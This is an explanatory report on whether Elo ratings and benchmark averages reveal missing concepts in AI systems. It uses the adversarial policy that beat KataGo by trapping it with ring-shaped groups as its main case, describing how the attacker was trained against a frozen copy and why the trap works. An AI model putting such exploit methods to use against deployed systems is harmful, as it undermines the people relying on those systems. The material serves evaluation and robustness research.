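# Do high ratings and benchmark averages show that an AI system has the basic concepts of its task?

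## What do ratings measure, and what is it to have a concept?

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated its rating at about 4500, compared with 3845 for the best human player at the time. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and a co-author of that paper, beat KataGo in 2022 by luring it into building a ring-shaped group, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the trick is simple enough to teach to another person. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that people can also easily explain the defence to novices.

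KataGo's 4500 is an aggregate rating, meaning one number that summarises performance over many cases. A language model's average mark on an exam and the crash rate of a fleet of self-driving cars are also aggregate ratings. Pelrine's win is a reason to check what goes into such a number before taking a good one as a sign that the system has grasped the basics of its task.

### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the best-known rating system for chess, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. Each player has a number $R$. From the numbers of two players, A and B, the system predicts A's expected score:

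$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. It depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 0.91, which is odds of ten to one.

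After the game the system compares the actual score $S_A$ with the expected one and moves the rating:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant $K$ sets how fast ratings move. Suppose A has 1800 points, B has 1600, and $K$ is 32. A's expected score is 0.76. A gains 7.7 points if it wins, drops 8.3 if it draws, and drops 24.3 if it loses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A averages 0.76 against opponents like B, its gains and losses cancel over time and its rating stays where it is.

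This calculation uses only the result of the game. A program that misjudges a rare kind of stone group can therefore earn as many points as one that judges every group correctly, as long as its opponents seldom steer the game towards that kind.

Ratings also assume that players' strengths fit on a single scale. KataGo's rating of 4500 was estimated through comparisons with other programs, not from games against the world's best player. Wang and colleagues started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, and so rated it at least 400 points higher. They estimated the remaining differences from games between programs and some extrapolation. Without search, KataGo was rated at about 2738, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits (positions that the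 program examines by search before each move), its rating was 1762 points higher. With KataGo at 4500 and the best human at 3845, the formula gives the human an expected score of about 2 points in 100 games.

This chain works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and by the margin that the numbers imply. Wang and colleagues state that they assume this. The assumption may be fine for most opponents, but it fails for an amateur who knows about the ring.

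### Benchmark averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and a benchmark average is the share of items a system answers correctly. Two well-known benchmarks for language models are MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A benchmark average seems closer to a measure of knowledge than an Elo rating does, because it is based on correct answers rather than results against opponents.

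A benchmark average still leaves out most of the information in the test results. Suppose two models each answer 920 of 1,000 questions correctly, so both score 92%. The first model's 80 errors are spread over every topic, while the second model missed all 80 questions that involve percentages and no others. How much a weakness with percentages lowers the score depends on the case mix, meaning how often each kind of case appears. The people who compiled the test set that mix when they chose the questions.

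*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists further drawbacks of fixed tests. Their questions are not open-ended, so they miss much of how people use a chatbot. The tests can also become contaminated over time, because their questions may appear in a model's training data. And for many complex tasks, a definitive right answer is hard to establish or doesn't exist.

### Leaderboards built from votes

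Their alternative was to let users judge the answers. On Chatbot Arena, now simply Arena, a visitor types any question and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 the site had collected more than 10 million of these comparisons and every major AI lab was using it.

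Arena treats votes as game results. It first used ordinary Elo updates and later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts results with the same curve. Elo adjusts ratings after each game, whereas Arena now fits all the votes together, which Chiang and colleagues considered better for statistical estimation. The published scores keep the chess scale, so a 400-point lead still means odds of ten to one.

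The leading models have very similar ratings on that scale. In the first week of September 2026, the top two had 1507 and 1505 points and all of the top ten were above 1492, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A 15-point lead corresponds to winning 52% of the votes.

Giving each model a single score is a strong simplification here too. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are a larger and a smaller model from the same family. Their results against shared opponents imply that the larger one should win 60.3% of their direct contests, a lead of 73 rating points. It won 64.7%, a lead of about 105. Votes between closely related models were generally more lopsided than the scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so a single score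 can rank models tolerably well and still mispredict the results of particular kinds of match.

The votes measure preference, which is a bigger departure from the benchmark idea than any of the statistics. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that works in much the same way, to see how presentation relates to winning. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, after accounting for length, vocabulary and other features of style. That is roughly 18 points on the Elo scale, more than the spread of Arena's September top ten. The comparison is loose because these are two different sites and Arena has its own style correction, as its *FAQ* mentions. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more.

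The adjusted ranking may not be the true one. The associations don't prove that bold text causes people to vote for an answer, and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted version measures capability better.

The votes also reflect more than style. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between users and expert raters. In a related arena for models that search the web, experts and users agreed on 68% of a small sample with ties left out, where chance would give 50%. Even so, *Search Arena* (2025) explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. That seems right, because people often ask chatbots things they don't know, and voters can't penalise a wrong sum if they can't check it.

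### What it is to have a concept

In this report, a concept is a rule or category that determines what is correct across a class of cases, both common and rare. A system has the concept if it can classify those cases correctly, use the classification to accomplish a task, and reason with it, including in cases unlike any it has encountered.

The distinction between even and odd numbers is a basic concept. A whole number is even if it divides by two without remainder, and odd otherwise. Children in Western countries typically learn to tell even from odd in about their first two years of school, according to *Measuring spontaneous and automatic processing of magnitude and parity information*. Someone who has the concept can classify 48, and also 60,318,274, which they have probably never seen. They know that a class of 27 children can't split into pairs without leaving one over. They can also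 work out, without trying examples, that two odd numbers always add up to an even one.

A program that stores the answer for every number below 1,000 would score 100% on a test drawn from those numbers. It would still lack the concept, and could only guess the answer for 1,001.

It is less clear whether a program has the concept of an even number if it looks at the last digit and answers "even" for 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. In ordinary notation this always works, however large the number. But the rule alone doesn't connect evenness with pairing up children, and it fails in base three, where four is written 11 and the program would call it odd. The program can reliably classify numbers in one notation, which is part of what a person with the concept can do. The example suggests that a claim that a system has a concept should specify which cases it covers. Otherwise two people can agree on all the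 facts and still argue about whether the system has the concept.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, make a similar distinction for game-playing programs. A "champion" in their sense is good at winning. An "expert" finds a correct move in every position, including positions that a champion would never let arise. An Elo rating is evidence about whether a program is a champion.

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky (1965) used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for its actual use, where distraction and the limits of memory interfere. He thought linguists should describe competence, using what people say as evidence. Chomsky meant something mental by competence, but the terms can be used for machines without that implication. A system's competence is then what it can do, and its performance is what it does on a particular occasion.

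People often make mistakes when applying concepts they have. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 230 of 300 healthy adults got the total wrong when adding up a series of numbers, and 184 of them gave the same wrong answer, 5,000, instead of 4,100. It would be odd to conclude that three in four adults can't add. Speed can vary too. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* found that people take longer to judge whether some numbers are odd or even than others, although the rule is the same for every number.

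Performance can also overstate competence. The program with the stored table performs perfectly on small numbers but has no competence beyond them. So neither a success nor a failure is enough on its own to show whether a system has a concept. Researchers disagree about when a failure reveals a missing concept and when it is a slip, an occasional error by a system that usually handles the same kind of case correctly.

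### The question

How far should a high aggregate rating raise our confidence that a given concept is present? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{high rating} \mid \text{concept present})}{P(\text{high rating} \mid \text{concept missing})}$$

Suppose 95% of systems with the concept reach the rating, and so do 90% of systems without it, because cases that require the concept hardly ever come up. The fraction is then 95/90, or about 1.06, and somebody who began with 50% confidence that a system has the concept should move to 51%. If only 5% of systems without the concept reached the rating, the fraction would be 95/5, or 19, and the same person should move to 95%.

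So an impressive rating can be excellent evidence that a system has one concept and nearly worthless as evidence that it has another, depending on how much lacking the concept would have lowered the rating. Gleave and colleagues note that the ring-shaped positions rarely occur in human games, so the missing concept seems to have lowered KataGo's rating very little.

Whether a system has a concept is a separate question from whether it is useful. A Go player can learn a great deal from KataGo whether or not the program handles rings correctly, and a system with a perfect grasp of parity may be of no use to anybody. The definition above concerns which cases a system gets right and what it can do with them, so tests can provide evidence about that without settling whether machines are conscious or "really" understand.

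## How large a gap can an average or an Elo rating hide?

The value of a high score as evidence depends on how much a missing concept would have lowered it, which for a benchmark average is easy to work out. Sort the test items into kinds, and let $w_k$ be the share of items of kind $k$ and $p_k$ the system's success rate on them. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

If the system fails every item of kind $k$ and nothing else changes, the score falls by $w_k p_k$. A success rate can't exceed 1, so the loss is at most $w_k$. Failing every item of a kind that makes up 1% of the test therefore lowers the score by at most one percentage point, however basic the concept those items test.

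Suppose that 10 items in a benchmark of 1,000 depend on telling odd numbers from even ones. A system that gets 891 of the other 990 items right scores 90% if it also gets 9 of these 10 right, and 89.1% if it gets all 10 wrong.

The missing concept lowers the score by 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the score's standard error. The 1,000 items are a sample of the questions that the compilers could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the usual measure of this variation, and here it is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points. To make the loss twice the standard error, the compilers would need about 4,400 items in the same proportions. If only one item in 1,000 depended on the concept, they would need about 440,000, because making a concept ten times rarer multiplies the required number by a hundred.

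The individual answers are much more informative than the average. If errors were independent, a system with a 90% success rate would fail all ten parity items about once in ten billion attempts. Scoring those items separately from the rest would therefore expose the gap, but only if someone knows which items to separate.

By the same formula, a high average rules out total failure on any kind of item that is common in the test. A system that scores 94% fails 6% of the items, so the kinds it fails completely can't make up more than 6% of the test.

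### The cost in Elo points

Now take a program that plays opponents of its own strength, and suppose that one game in 1,000 turns on some concept. With the concept, the program would win half of those games. Without it, the program loses them all, and its expected score drops from 0.5 to 0.4995. Around equal ratings, the slope of the Elo curve is

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}\,E(1-E) \approx 0.00144 \text{ per point}$$

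so a drop of 0.0005 costs about 0.35 rating points. KataGo's estimated lead over the best human was 655.

Detecting such a small loss takes a great many games. If there are no draws, the result of one game between equal players has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average over $n$ games has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. With four million games, two standard errors equal 0.0005.

| Games that turn on the concept | Rating points lost | Games needed to detect the loss |
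|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35 | 400 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.35 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.035 | 400 million |

### Who chooses the cases

In a game, unlike a benchmark, the players' moves determine the mix of cases, so a strong player can avoid those it handles badly. A chess player who is weak in blocked positions can choose openings that seldom lead to them. A program trained on wins and losses can develop the same habit. If it usually lost from a certain kind of position, it learns to rate such positions as bad and avoids them. If it then reaches them once in 10,000 games instead of once in 1,000, it regains about 0.3 rating points but still plays those positions as badly as before.

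A program can steer away from dangerous positions only if it evaluates them as bad. If it wrongly evaluates them as safe, its Elo rating may still suffer very little when its opponents are similar programs that make the same mistake. Two copies of one program will average 50% against each other, whatever mistakes they share.

An adversary is a player or program trained or instructed to find the cases in which one particular system fails, and it changes the weights by making those cases more common. If it can bring about the weak case in every game, $w_k$ rises from 0.001 to 1, and a program with $p_k = 0$ loses every game. Pelrine beat KataGo by bringing about such a case, the ring. Worst-case performance, which is how a system does on the cases hardest for it, is the smallest of the $p_k$, and it barely affects the average when the weight of that case is tiny.

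### Results that run in a circle

Elo ratings also assume that strength is transitive, so they can't represent results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Benchmark averages don't have quite the same problem.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses the simplest case, rock-paper-scissors, to show how badly Elo can fail. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so the formula gives each side a 50% chance of winning every pairing, although paper beats rock every time.

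For a real example, they fitted Elo ratings to the results of eight Go programs, seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and one called Zen. Three of these form a cycle in which each tends to beat one of the other two and lose to the other: a version of AlphaGo using its value network (which estimates who is winning), another using its policy network (which suggests moves), and Zen.

| Pairing (win rate of the first-named) | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
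|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v. policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that once the ratings settle, each player's predicted total score matches its actual total. But many different tables of results have the same totals. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, a 2026 review of the model that Arena uses, explains that $n$ players have $n(n-1)/2$ pairings, while their ratings contain only $n-1$ free numbers. For 100 players, that is 99 numbers to describe 4,950 pairings.

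*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle, such as A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the favourite against both opponents. But if all pairs play equally often, B gets a higher rating because it beats C so much more often than A does, which gives it a higher expected total from one game against each opponent (1.40 wins against A's 1.10).

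How much this matters for strong players is less clear. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that circles occur mostly in middling play. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height stands for strength and width for the number of ways that strategies of similar strength can beat one another in circles. The top is narrow at the bottom, wide in the middle and narrow again near perfect play. They prove that in Go the wide part contains a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The proof uses rather artificial players, which identify themselves by placing their opening stones in a coded order and then win or lose on purpose depending on their opponent.

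They also found the shape in nine real games, in most cases by generating about 1,000 players from standard search programs of varying strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where circular results were most pronounced at middle Elo levels.

This is a decent argument for trusting ratings near the top, but a weaker defence of superhuman programs. The narrow tip of the shape is perfect play, and a program can be far better than any human and still be some way below that. The sampled players also weren't searching for one opponent's weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues mention that human players found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and that AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, was trained with "exploiters" that looked for such weaknesses.

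### Better rating methods

Several methods add the information that a single rating lacks. In the simplest version of multidimensional Elo, which produced the last column of the Go table, each player $i$ has a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$. The predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ is

$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve that Elo uses, with the scale of the ratings adjusted. The extra term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A all at once. Bertrand and colleagues dropped $r$ altogether and used only a pair of numbers for each player. Their method puts the players in the A, B and C example in the right order, and it predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo did.

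Nash averaging, also from Balduzzi and colleagues, corrects for the mix of opponents. Imagine that two people each secretly pick a competitor, and the two competitors play each other. Each person can randomise the pick so that no competitor does better than even against it on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each option a third of the time. Nash averaging rates every competitor by its expected result against that random mix. Adding ten copies of scissors to a tournament would raise rock's Elo rating, because rock would win more of its games, but its Nash average would stay the same. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to programs that play Atari video games, human performance tied with the best programs of the time.

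On tests with many tasks, Nash averaging puts most of the weight on the hardest ones, which evaluators don't always want. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, instead compared models with each other on every task, giving weight to tasks that separate them. On August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks, Elo ratings and plain averages gave nearly identical results. Deviation ratings put four models in a tie for first place because each was better than the others at something. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at generating code, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising.

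A tie of that kind describes models with different strengths more accurately than a ranking does. But all these methods reanalyse existing results, so reweighting the data won't reveal the gap if no opponent ever builds a ring or no test item requires parity.

### What a clean record shows

A system that has never failed in testing can still have a nonzero failure rate. By the rule of three, after $n$ independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/n$.

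Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero, and stated it for groups of more than 30 patients, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe it as very accurate for large $n$ in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a disaster can't exclude a disaster rate of 1%.

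The Go program ELF OpenGo had a shorter record of 20 wins in 20 games against professionals, which was used to anchor KataGo's rating. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% on its chance of losing such a game, and the exact calculation gives 14%. So those 20 games alone don't quite support the assumption that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time.

The rule also bounds only the overall failure rate on the mix of cases tested. Suppose a program wins 1,000 games in a row and a concept matters in one game out of 1,000. There is a 37% chance that the concept never came up. To show with 95% confidence that the program fails at most 1% of the cases that depend on the concept, a tester needs about 300 such cases without a failure. Collecting them from ordinary games would take around 300,000 games, but a tester who can construct the positions needs only the 300. Winning every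 game against ordinary opponents doesn't bound the failure rate against an adversary, because an adversary produces a different mix of cases.

### The case for aggregates

In practice, abilities tend to be correlated across systems, although each weakness has been treated as independent so far. If systems that lack a concept are usually weak in other ways too, a high score is evidence that a system has the concept, even if no test item requires it.

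There is a lot of evidence that language models good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 that their orders were unrelated. The correlation is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

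Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and called the common element a general factor. One way to measure it is to look for the weighted sum of all the benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The share that this first component captures depends on the sample:

- 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, in Krakauer (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human tests.
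- 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, in Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*.
- About half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied collection and had to fill in missing scores.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method, factor analysis, and attributed 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks to one factor.

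The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this regularity into a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained on average 81% of the variance in a benchmark's scores. The capability numbers also explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of an outside measure, the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. That horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

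Aggregates can also predict scores on tests that a model hasn't taken. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gathered answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. Their procedure chooses each question for a new model based on its previous answers. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Zhu held out benchmarks designed to stand in for paid professional work and predicted a model's scores on them from its average on the others. That average explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors raised the figure only to 81%.

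A language model's general score therefore predicts well how it will do on an unfamiliar exam, and anyone who dismisses such scores as meaningless has to account for that.

### How far the general factor reaches

Benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. A sample that runs from old models to new ones will therefore show strong correlations even if contemporary models have quite different strengths. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to estimate the size of the drop precisely. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% to 64% once reasoning models arrived, but those figures come from eight and four models respectively, so they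 are weak evidence.

The general factor is also weaker in some domains. *DEPART* (2026) compared models across languages. A model's overall level accounted for 66.7% of the variance in language understanding, but in reasoning the largest share (46.3%) came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. These deviations were typically about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference in overall level.

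The ranking of the very top models also depends heavily on how they are scored. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) re-ranked more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard by an estimate of their general factor. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

Whether the factor extends to untested concepts depends on what causes it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who raise it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark data look much the same either way. In the deep world, a high score is good evidence about an untested concept, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only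 about what developers chose to work on.

Epoch AI's analysis found a weak second component that distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models, which are good at carrying out computer tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on computer tasks and the gains didn't fully carry over. The evidence does seem slight, because the component was only borderline significant.

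### What the remaining variance can contain

A model can have large gaps even when a strong general factor predicts its scores well. If the factor explains 80% of the variance in a benchmark's scores, the typical prediction error is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, of the scores' standard deviation. When the standard deviation is 15 points, the typical error is nearly 7 points, about what Krumdick and colleagues achieved. A model could fail every item of a kind that makes up 7% of the test and still score within the typical error of its prediction.

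A missing rare concept accounts for far less of the variance than that. If half of all models lacked the parity concept entirely, the two groups' scores on the benchmark with 10 parity items in 1,000 would differ by 0.9 points. This difference would add a standard deviation of 0.45 points, which is less than 0.1% of the variance when the overall standard deviation is 15. A general factor that explained 99% of the variance would leave room for about ten unrelated concepts like this, each missing from half the models. The factor studies mostly start from benchmark averages, where such gaps have already shrunk almost to nothing.

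Hardy and colleagues avoided some of this by analyzing answers to individual items. They also found a strong general factor, along with abilities specific to each benchmark. They found some pairs of items that a model tended to get either both right or both wrong, for reasons that none of their statistical models captured. They point out that two models can have identical scores on every benchmark and still differ in their underlying abilities.

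Some gaps do not show up in the variance at any level of detail. Factor analysis works from differences between models, so an ability that nearly every model has will not appear as a factor, as the *ADELE technical blog* notes. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either. If all the models in a sample failed every parity item, they would all lose the same few marks, and the correlations between their scores would not change.

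## Why did superhuman Go programs misjudge circular groups?

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other strong Go programs misjudged large ring-shaped groups. They had learned mainly by playing against themselves, so their usual opponent had the same weakness and rarely exploited it.

### Liberties, capture and safety

Go players place stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and a stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

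A group is safe, or "alive", if the opponent can't capture it by any sequence of moves. Players usually achieve this by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone placed in either would have no liberties.

A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is normally dead. Players tend to leave dead stones on the board, because capturing them takes moves. The exception is when the surrounding stones are in danger too. If neither group has two eyes, each player tries to capture the other's group first. The group with fewer liberties is usually captured, so judging the race correctly depends on counting liberties.

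### How the trap works

Wang and colleagues annotated a typical game between KataGo and the adversary they trained against it. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human in KataGo's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the square was dead, and KataGo gradually surrounded it. The adversary played most of its other stones near the edges and left the centre to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps the trap work, because KataGo then ignores moves in an area where it is already strong.

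At move 74, the adversary began to surround the stones that enclosed its square, which took more than 100 moves. KataGo's stones had by then joined into a ring, with the adversary's stones inside and outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin with one straightforward move, but it played elsewhere. After that it could no longer save the ring, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

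In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% most of the way through. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the adversary captures the circular group.

A human defender would capture the stones inside the ring first, since they have few liberties and cannot gain more. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur can defend correctly nearly 100% of the time.

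### How the adversary learned it

The team did not know about this weakness until they found it by training a new program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The new program began with random play and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

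The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo because it would have learned little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version. Its last opponent was the full-strength network with 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary trained this way got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then ran the training again. The second adversary learned to exploit circular groups. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and less than 2% as many games.

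The ring adversary won all of 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. The adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary won 82% of 50 games against a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games against ten million, where one move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

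Wang and colleagues also took ten games KataGo had lost and had it search longer at the last position from which it could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games KataGo had played at a stronger setting, it failed to find a winning move even with a billion visits. The adversary had learned to set the trap further ahead. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

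Search can fail to correct the error because it relies on KataGo's network to select which lines to examine and to evaluate the positions they reach. If the network rates the circular group as safe, the search will spend most of its visits on other parts of the board.

### The adversary's implied rating

A 97% win rate corresponds to a rating difference of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.97}{0.03} \approx 604 \text{ points}$$

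KataGo's estimated rating was 4500 with 512 visits, and it is stronger with 4,096 visits. Based on its results against KataGo, the adversary would therefore be rated at least 5100. The best human at the time was rated 3845 and should score about one point in 1,400 games against a player rated 5100.

Tony Wang, one of the paper's lead authors and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server. Over more than 2,300 games, the adversary settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level.

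The adversary's search modeled these human opponents as KataGo, so it predicted their moves poorly. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped it win many more games, since the adversary transfers badly even between versions of KataGo.

The adversary performs like a player rated 5100 against KataGo but like a beginner against the public. No single rating can predict both sets of results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and a novice beats the adversary.

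### Other programs and human players

To test whether the weakness was specific to one network, Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

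People transferred the trick to other programs much better than the adversary did. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then, playing without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He captured the ring in the fifteenth game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win, according to the project's page *Human games*.

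Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a nine-stone head start and won again. A top professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. Other players have since used circular groups to beat the programs FineArt, Sai and Golaxy.

### Double-counting around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation based on how its network handles information. The network is convolutional, so it processes the board in layers, and in each layer every point combines information only from its immediate neighbours. Information from the far side of a group has to move one point at a time, over many layers.

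A natural way for such a network to count liberties is for each stone to pass on a running total. In simplified form, let $\ell_i$ be the liberties that stone $i$ contributes, with each liberty credited to one stone only. The message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is then

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where $k$ runs over the other stones of the group next to $i$. A stone reports its own liberties plus everything it has heard from the other directions.

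This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, where only one route connects any two stones. Information about each liberty reaches each stone once, and the messages stop changing once they have travelled from the tips of the branches.

A ring has no ends, so messages passed from stone to stone keep circulating. Suppose 20 stones form a ring with five liberties in total. After 20 rounds, each stone has received the full count from both directions, which makes 10. After 40 rounds, the messages have gone round twice and the count is 20. The group is in danger if the enemy surrounds it, but a count of 20 makes it look safe.

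KataGo's real calculation is certainly messier than this, because nobody programmed it. A hand-written routine gives the network liberty counts, but only for groups with three or fewer liberties, so the network has to estimate larger counts itself.

To avoid the error, an algorithm would need to track where each liberty came from. That would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, and Wu thinks KataGo would have gained almost nothing from it in ordinary games. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. A notable case turns up in top professional play only every few years. Even if they occurred in one game in 1,000, misjudging them would lower KataGo's rating by only the third of a point calculated earlier. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and a few layers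 are enough to recognise them.

Wu was over 70% confident that this account is broadly right. The best evidence comes from pairs of positions that differ only in whether the ring is complete. When Wu edited positions to break the ring, the misjudgement disappeared, even if the enemy stones inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar pairs by changing the colour of one or two stones. Their edits changed the score by at most a point and didn't affect the safety of any group or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the clearest difference appeared in a few channels of the 26th layer, and training on ring positions later changed those same channels.

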